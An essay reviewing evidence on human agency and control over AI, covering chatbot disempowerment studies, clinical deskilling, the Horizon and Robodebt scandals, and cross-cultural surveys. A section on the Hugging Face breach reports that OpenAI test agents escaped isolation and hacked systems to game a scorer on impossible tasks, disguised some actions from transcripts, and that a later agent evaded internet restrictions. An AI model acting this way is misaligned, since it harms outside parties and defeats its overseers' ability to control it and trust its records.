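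Asking people whether they feel in control wouldn't be enough either. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users. Many felt more capable, but the researchers warn that this feeling may not turn into lasting ability. Marcoccia's participants also felt surer of themselves, but got most of the answers wrong.

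Domination is harder to detect by experiment than interference, because it depends on what someone could do. Yang measured interference, in Pettit's sense, when people sent the altered letter. But the people with the obedient assistant were using a program that could just as easily have given them the altered letter. A company that could do this to its customers whenever it liked, with nobody able to stop it, would dominate all of them, including those who always got the letter they asked for. An experiment that measured only behavior would miss this, because those customers would behave exactly like free people.

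A review board approved the procedure in Yang's study beforehand, and the participants learned about the scripted replies at the end. To find out whether a company's customers have similar protection, researchers would have to look outside the laboratory at who can change the assistant's instructions and whether customers would learn of the changes.

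## What records of use and reported incidents show

The companies that run AI assistants hold most of the evidence about how people use them outside the laboratory. For *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues classified 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and one colleague worked at Anthropic. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had already warned of gradual disempowerment.

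### Conversations with Claude

The researchers looked for conversations in which a person could end up with false beliefs, replace her moral judgment with the assistant's, or hand over actions that should express her values. In one example, someone who values a forest is too busy to comment on a plan to clear it, so she asks an AI to draft the comment, and the draft doesn't say what she thinks. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on her values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off under this definition.

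To protect users' privacy, Claude models read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, and a larger model rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". A user who said she trusted only Claude's ethical guidance would count as severe. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one step of human ratings. That is a weak check, because a model that rated everything "mild" would also be within one step of every human rating except "severe".

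Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 could have seriously distorted someone's beliefs, though at that rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe cases of people handing over their moral judgment or their decisions were rarer still. Moderate or severe cases of any sort made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development, the most common use of Claude.

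These ratings describe what a conversation might do to someone, but the researchers also found signs of actual effects. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that users had adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018%, that they had acted against their own values. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then felt that it wasn't really them speaking, much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict disowns the craving that moves him. The true figures are probably higher, since few people go back to a chatbot to report that its advice turned out badly.

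In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got better ratings than average. Ratings were lower where users had clearly come to regret an action, but higher than average where they had adopted false beliefs. That is what one would expect if people can't tell when they have been misled. Some users may also want to be told what to do.

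A company that trained its assistant to please users could therefore make it worse for them. The researchers tested a model that Anthropic uses to score possible replies during training, and found that its scores did little to encourage or discourage disempowering replies. Among the conversations that users rated, worrying ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, its users had changed, or only the mix of users who gave ratings had changed.

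Anthropic had an interest in low numbers, and outsiders can't check them because the conversations are private. But the team published its finding about user ratings, which is unflattering to the product, and released its classification instructions so that other companies could repeat the work. The figures apply only to Claude, and the researchers saw each conversation separately, so they could not follow any user over time.

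### Feeling more capable

Beacock and colleagues spent time with users, and they explain why people keep using chatbots that fail them. Google funded the research and employed several of the researchers. One participant, an American business owner they call Rhonda, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her with much more important things, including escaping a religious cult. Participants like her seemed to care less about whether the chatbot was reliable than about whether they felt more capable using it.

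People with the least stable lives reported the largest gains. Angela, for example, had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends. She called her chatbot her nutritionist, her adviser and her "big sister", and credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. In the Claude conversations, the risk of disempowerment was higher when there were signs of distress or crisis. So the people who feel they gain the most from a chatbot may also be the ones it could most easily harm.

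A classifier that read only Angela's conversations might record that an AI judged her relationship and she accepted its verdict, whereas Angela says that she took control of her life. By Prunkl's standard, her opinion matters a great deal because she has lived with the decision and still stands by it. But her opinion isn't conclusive, because the chatbot that helped her decide may also have helped her form that opinion.

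The main group included only daily chatbot users, so it left out people who had tried one and given it up. Participants rarely felt that their new abilities extended to society. Elsa, a German actor and support worker, felt powerless over what AI would do to society. "I can't stop it," she said. A person can gain control of her own errands and career while feeling that people like her have no control over the technology.

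### Doctors without the software

Another participant, Travis, had caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". Medical records can be a better test of a fear like his than interviews. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the exam.

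In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software. They compared examinations the doctors did without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning.

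The result is consistent with Bainbridge's argument, but the study doesn't prove that the software caused the fall. It didn't randomly assign examinations to the two periods, so differences in patients or season may have contributed, or detection may already have been falling. The margin of error is also wide, from a drop of 1.6 percentage points to one of 10.5.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 examinations, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across, a cruder measure than the Polish one.

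| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group had clearly gained or lost skill by the end of the trial. The trial could have missed a small loss, especially because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, a loss as large as the Polish one falls outside the trial's margin of error.

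The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when they did their unassisted examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may be temporary. A simpler possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the software enough to get out of practice, since they found no more polyps with it than without it, and some doctors disliked its sound.

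If the software did cause the fall in Poland, Bainbridge's remedy of regular manual work may not be enough, since the doctors were already doing some examinations without it.

### Horizon and Robodebt

The subpostmasters who ran Britain's local post offices could not check for themselves whether Horizon was right. The Post Office introduced this accounting system, made by the technology company Fujitsu, from 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. Sir Wyn Williams, who led the public inquiry, reported in July 2025 that courts had convicted about 1,000 people and that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened.

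In 2019, the High Court ruled on a case that Alan Bates and 554 other claimants had brought against the Post Office over its Horizon accounting software. It found that subpostmasters could not record in Horizon that they disputed a shortfall, so they had to ring a helpline instead. It also found that software errors could create false shortfalls and that, despite the Post Office's denials, Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

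Even in criminal trials, subpostmasters struggled to challenge the Horizon computer system. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. Some subpostmasters went to prison after they took the blame for faults in a system they didn't control. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose what it knew.

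Australia's government reversed the burden of proof more openly. From 2015, under a scheme later known as Robodebt, it compared the fortnightly earnings reported by people on benefits with their yearly income in tax records. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits. The government could spread her earnings evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and treat her as having worked while claiming benefits. She then had to prove she owed nothing, often with payslips from years before.

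A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes found in 2023 that the scheme had been illegal and called it "crude and cruel". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the averaging method had no proper legal basis. Some people contested their debts before a tribunal and won, but the government didn't appeal and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so most other people never heard that the method had failed. The scheme ran until late 2019, and by then the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

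Neither system was intelligent. Horizon kept accounts, and Robodebt's central mistake was to divide annual income evenly across fortnights. The harm required only an institution that treated a machine's output as proof and could make people pay. In Pettit's terms, the Post Office used Horizon to dominate its subpostmasters.

A more intelligent program might have prevented some of the errors, since it could have requested the woman's payslips before calculating a debt. It could also have made the remaining errors harder to expose. A lawyer can quickly explain to a judge why averaging is wrong, but nobody on the intensive-care ward could have explained why the software had marked down patients from one rural clinic.

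In both countries, people succeeded as a group after failing on their own. Each subpostmaster could believe that she was the only one with a shortfall she couldn't explain, until Bates brought hundreds of them into one case. The tribunal's unpublished decisions isolated Robodebt's victims in a similar way. A right of appeal protects people much better if they can find out who else has appealed and what happened.

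### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Horizon and Robodebt produced figures for their owners to act on. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing acted by themselves, in a way the company says it didn't intend. The tests measured how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran them in an environment isolated from the internet, with certain safeguards disabled so that the results would reflect the models' true abilities.

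The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of the company's data-processing systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private collections of code.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had received tasks that a mistake in the test made impossible. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and seem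 to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They expected it to check whether they had solved the tasks in the intended way, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never included such a check.

On this account, the agents were pursuing a test score and had no plan to rule anyone. They resemble Wiener's bottle factory, except that the factory had no information about what its owner would have wanted. The agents' written reasoning shows that some recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks, and joined in anyway.

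Experts disagreed over whom to blame. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools objected to calling the AI rogue, because people had chosen to switch off the safeguards and the system had followed its instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said that, as far as anyone could tell, the agents had carried out the attack by themselves, with more autonomy than he had previously seen in such an operation.

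Cools is right about responsibility, since OpenAI chose the test and the safeguards. But METR's findings, published a month later, count against his claim that the system followed instructions, because the agents did something nobody had asked for.

METR's investigation had limits. The researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though the researchers say the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions. They also found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts examined, always on a small scale. Even this small share matters because people who supervise agents depend on such records to know what the agents have done.

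### How much one case can prove

A single well-documented case can show that AI agents are able to escape a test and cooperate in an attack without human direction, but not how often they would. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority took part, but many of those had impossible tasks and all were working with reduced safeguards. OpenAI says that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the behaviour. Anthropic has also said that its models breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to a July 2026 report by Anadolu Agency.

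Nobody can calculate an incident rate from the cases that become public, because people investigate disasters but seldom report on periods when nothing goes wrong. Some incidents also go unnoticed. The public knows about Horizon because the claimants eventually won, and there may be other faulty accounting systems whose victims paid without contesting the debt.

Reported cases are an even poorer guide to future trends. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to check whether particular training rewarded the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Developers may be able to correct the behaviour if training caused it, but if it appears whenever a capable agent meets an impossible task, it could become more common as companies give agents harder work.

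### Stopping the systems afterwards

OpenAI could have intervened before the July attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* describes one of these signs, which an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, discovered only after the attack. In May, OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and apparently used them to test Hugging Face's network for weaknesses. OpenAI said that it had already disclosed the May event, and the researchers found no evidence that the agents had broken in then.

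OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, about six days after the attack ended and after Hugging Face had already detected the intruders. Like Wiener's patient with locomotor ataxia, OpenAI lacked feedback. It could have shut the agents down at any moment during the attack, but it didn't know that it needed to.

OpenAI stopped some of its work once it knew about the problem. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports that the company announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks while it strengthened its test environments and monitoring. But on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and said it would pause other work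 in which its most capable models could use tools. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, because it hadn't reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

During the attack, people had lost command of their machines, since nobody at OpenAI was directing the agents or knew what they were doing. Afterwards the company could still stop the agents and pause its training, and no agent prevented it. That ability is reassuring only if the harm done before anyone notices can be repaired, as the theft of a collection of code may be. For harm that can't be repaired, Bainbridge's advice about failures too fast for anyone to stop would apply to AI agents as well.

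The shelved model is also a small example that suggests OpenAI's managers could change course and hold back at least one product, even though they might lose money. The evidence that they are in command will be stronger if they still withhold the model after competitors release something similar.

Hugging Face had even less control than OpenAI. It could defend its own systems but had no say in OpenAI's decisions about whether to run the test, which safeguards to switch off and when to resume training. It didn't learn whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI told it on 20 July.

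## What surveys show across countries and faiths

Few people have been through anything like the Horizon prosecutions, but most already have opinions about how much control over AI they want. Surveys can record those opinions and compare them between countries, but they can't measure the danger, since people often fear the wrong things. A survey of subpostmasters in 1999, for example, would probably have found that few were afraid of accounting software.

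### Control and connection

In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), Xiao Ge and colleagues asked European American, African American and Chinese respondents to imagine their ideal AI and rate how important it was to control it and to feel connected to it. Chinese respondents cared less about control and more about connection than European Americans did. They were also more likely to prefer AI that could influence people. African American respondents resembled European Americans in some ways and Chinese respondents in others.

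Ge and colleagues explain this by two views of the self. In the independent view, which they associate with European Americans, a person is separate from her surroundings and acts on them. In the interdependent view, which they associate with China, a person is part of her surroundings, and they also act on her. Someone with the interdependent view may not be alarmed by a machine that influences her, because her family and neighbours influence her all the time.

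The researchers call their evidence preliminary, and it doesn't show that Chinese respondents would accept a machine as their master. The survey asked about an ideal AI, which presumably behaves well. People may also care less about controlling a machine themselves because they expect somebody else to control it.

In a 2025 paper, Dunigan Folk and colleagues reported that students in Canada with East Asian backgrounds expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than students with European backgrounds did. Chinese and Japanese adults differed from Americans in the same direction. This supports the half of Ge's result about connection, but it isn't a replication, because Folk's team studied attitudes to sociable chatbots and not the wish to control AI.

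The word "control" is hard to translate in surveys. A Chinese questionnaire could use *kongzhi*, which can also mean restraining or dominating someone, or *zhangwo*, which is closer to having a firm grasp of something. A person might want a firm grasp of what a machine does without wanting to dominate it. Careful researchers have a second translator turn the questions back into English, which catches plain mistakes but can miss this difference in tone.

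### Concern in 25 countries

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries in 2025 whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, at about 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%.

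These figures combine different fears. A translator who expects to lose her job and a man who expects machines to seize power would both count as "more concerned". The survey question also offers a middle answer, and earlier research found that people in some East Asian countries choose the middle of a scale more often than Americans do, so South Korea's low figure may partly reflect how Koreans answer questionnaires.

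Pew also asked whether people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the median country 55% did, compared with 89% in India and 22% in Greece. People who trust their government may feel less need for personal control, which could explain some of the differences that researchers attribute to culture. That trust might be misplaced, as it was for many people who received Robodebt letters.

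In August 2024, 55% of US adults told Pew they wanted more control over how AI was used in their lives, and by June 2025 about six in ten did. Among AI experts, 57% wanted more control, so the wish doesn't seem to come simply from ignorance of the technology.

Pew's question concerns a different kind of control from Ge's. A woman may want to stop her bank from using AI to judge her loan application because she objects to the bank's power over her, even if she has no wish to give orders to an AI herself.

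### Countries and faiths

Differences between countries in worry about AI are not reliable evidence of religion's influence, as South Korea shows. It was the least worried country in Pew's AI survey, but it is not mainly Buddhist. In a Pew survey published in 2024, about half of South Koreans had no religion and about a third called themselves Christian, more than twice as many as called themselves Buddhist. South Korea also has more industrial robots per factory worker than any other country, so familiarity with robots might explain its low level of worry as well as religious doctrine could.

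Ge's results raise a similar doubt. Most African Americans and most European Americans are Christian, yet the African American respondents' wishes about AI partly resembled those of the Chinese respondents. Sharing a religion evidently doesn't produce the same wishes, though African Americans and European Americans often attend different churches and have very different histories with slavery.

Comparing believers and unbelievers within one country is more informative than comparing countries. In a 2021 survey of 10,260 Americans, Pew found that highly religious people were more likely than others to say that brain implants for improving thought would meddle with nature. But an implant alters a person's body, and someone who objects to that may still be happy to let a program plan her week.

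In June 2025, 73% of American adults told Pew that AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. Many Christian, Jewish and Muslim writers would agree. An atheist might give the same answer because she thinks nobody should give such advice, so the figure doesn't reliably measure religious resistance to machines.

Even a strong link between faith and fear would not show which causes which. Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues reported in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023) that religious belief had fallen faster in places with more exposure to robots and AI. If they are right, unbelievers might be more comfortable with machines partly because living with machines weakened their belief.

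### Does Japan welcome robots because of its religions?

Joi Ito, whose manifesto prompted *Making Kin with the Machines*, made the best-known version of this claim in a 2018 essay for *Wired*. He argued that Westerners fear robots and Japanese people don't, because Shinto doesn't draw a sharp line between humans and the rest of the world. If rocks and tools can have spirits, people can accept a robot as another neighbour. People who fear that robots will rebel, by contrast, have usually first thought of them as slaves.

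Some evidence fits this. In a 2023 Ipsos survey of 31 countries, only 23% of Japanese respondents said that products using AI made them nervous, the lowest of any country, compared with 69% of Australians. A Buddhist temple in Chiba has held funerals for Aibo, Sony's robot dog. In a 2013 government survey, nearly two-thirds of Japanese adults said they would want carers to use robots if they needed care.

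The last figure contrasts with a 2012 European Union survey, in which 60% of people wanted to ban robots from caring for children, the elderly and the disabled, but the two surveys asked different questions. A Japanese woman who would like a machine to help her nurse lift her might still object to a robot looking after her grandson. In the same European survey, 70% had a positive view of robots in general, so a pollster could have made Europeans look friendly or hostile to robots by choosing which answer to report.

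Studies that put the same questions to people in Japan and elsewhere have often found that the Japanese are not especially enthusiastic about robots. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues gave 467 people in seven countries a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots, and reported in 2007 that the Americans were the least negative. The Japanese were not particularly positive, and they worried about what robots might do to society. Many respondents were interested in Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so they weren't typical of their countries. Karl MacDorman and colleagues compared Japanese and American university staff in *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (2009) and found that their attitudes were much alike.

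Low nervousness can also reflect low interest, since someone who has never used a chatbot has less reason to be nervous about one. Japan's communications ministry reported in 2025 that about 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 69% in the United States and 81% in China.

The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson offers a more political explanation in *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2018). She discusses the Shinto idea that vital forces are present in many kinds of things, but also shows how politicians and engineers promoted robots to serve conservative aims. In 2007 the government published Innovation 25, a plan for Japan's future that featured an imaginary family, the Inobes, with a household robot. Robertson argues that such robots were meant to preserve the conventional family and its division of labour between men and women, and to spare Japan from relying on immigrant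 carers.

Her criticism changes what a favorable survey answer means. A respondent who approves of care robots may be comparing them with a foreign nurse, or with giving up her job to look after her father-in-law. Her approval may therefore reflect her views on immigration or marriage more than any belief about spirits in machines. The criticism also relates to the fear that some people will rule others through machines, since the government and manufacturers decided what the robots were for.

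Observing behaviour is another way to check survey answers. The anthropologist James Wright spent months in a Japanese care home that was trying out robots. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), he describes how the robots made extra work for the staff, who largely stopped using them.

Religion may still have some influence. In *Religion-Related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots in the United States and Japan* (2023), Satoshi Ikari and colleagues found that the influence of these values differs between the two countries. A belief that makes an American kinder to robots may not have the same effect in Japan. Kindness to robots is also different from willingness to obey them. On the present evidence, Ito's explanation could explain some people's affection for robots, but not a national welcome, which the surveys only partly confirm.

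### What experts rank highest

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 272 specialists from 37 countries on 24 risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and may revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous answers and reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all.

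One of the 24 risks was loss of human agency and autonomy. The definition covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI making decisions that reduce human control. As a result, people might feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life or become "cognitively enfeebled".

MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, asked the experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about. The points showed how likely they thought each level was over the next five years, assuming "Business as Usual". Loss of agency was not among the five most severe risks, or among the five most often chosen when each expert could pick three top concerns from the whole list. A lack of specialists doesn't explain this, since 127 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in loss of agency, and only two other risks had more.

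The scoring method probably led experts to rate the loss of human autonomy as less severe. They judged severity by ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss and damage to privacy, civil rights and democratic norms, but not the loss of a person's ability to run her own life. An expert who foresaw a rich, safe and helpless population would have had trouble rating that outcome on the scale. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have found the thresholds easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change. Five years is also a short period for a process whose full effects Bainbridge expected to appear only in the next generation of operators.

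The experts were more worried about power centralization, in which those who own or control powerful AI gain wealth and influence at everyone else's expense. They ranked it fourth for severity and second among top concerns, and gave it an 18% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses would also count as catastrophic, so the estimate is not an 18% chance of tyranny.

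The experts who commented on loss of agency disagreed about who should prevent it. One held users primarily responsible, and so wanted people to learn when not to delegate. Another held the developers of general-purpose AI primarily responsible, because their designs determine how much autonomy users keep. A third chose loss of agency as a top concern because they expected others to neglect it. This expert thought that by the time the danger is obvious, people may depend too heavily on millions of interacting agents to switch them off.

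These are informed opinions, not measured frequencies. Some of the experts had nominated themselves, 79% were from Europe or North America, and people who study a risk may be unusually worried about it. Forecasting research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with accurate records do. Reading one another's reasons can correct misunderstandings but not a fear that the whole group shares.

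For most risks, the experts judged users and the general public the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI, governments and regulators the most responsible. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* calls this mismatch "a responsibility gap". It is almost the reverse of Matthias's gap, because the experts could name who should act but worried that those parties had too little reason to.

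### What companies admit

The same research group then checked whether large companies mention these risks in public. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 documents, mostly collected early in 2026, from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

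Four of the largest 100 companies acknowledged loss of human agency. All four were in the information sector, which includes software, telecommunications and publishing. None of the smaller ones in the sample did, so the researchers estimate that 0.4% of the largest 1,000 do, though the true figure could be as high as 3.1%.

| Risk | Experts' ranking for severity | Experts' ranking as a top concern | Largest 100 companies that acknowledge it |
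|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Top three | First | 35% |
| Power centralization | Fourth | Second | 0% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | Twentieth | Eighth | 6% |
| Loss of human agency | Below fifth | Below fifth | 4% |

Of the 100 largest companies, 41% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, more than acknowledged any other. Saeri and colleagues think companies tend to report what threatens their own finances and leave out harms to the public. A biased hiring program can lead to a lawsuit, and a cyberattack can close a factory. But a company that sells AI assistants may earn more if its customers gradually stop thinking for themselves.

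Mentioning human agency in a report doesn't prove that a company does anything to protect it, and some companies may give users real control without describing its absence as a risk. But customers and regulators usually can't inspect internal practices, so they can't tell a careful company that doesn't mention the risk from a careless one.

The review covered only publicly listed companies, so it left out OpenAI and Anthropic, whose assistants and agents appear in much of the evidence about lost control.
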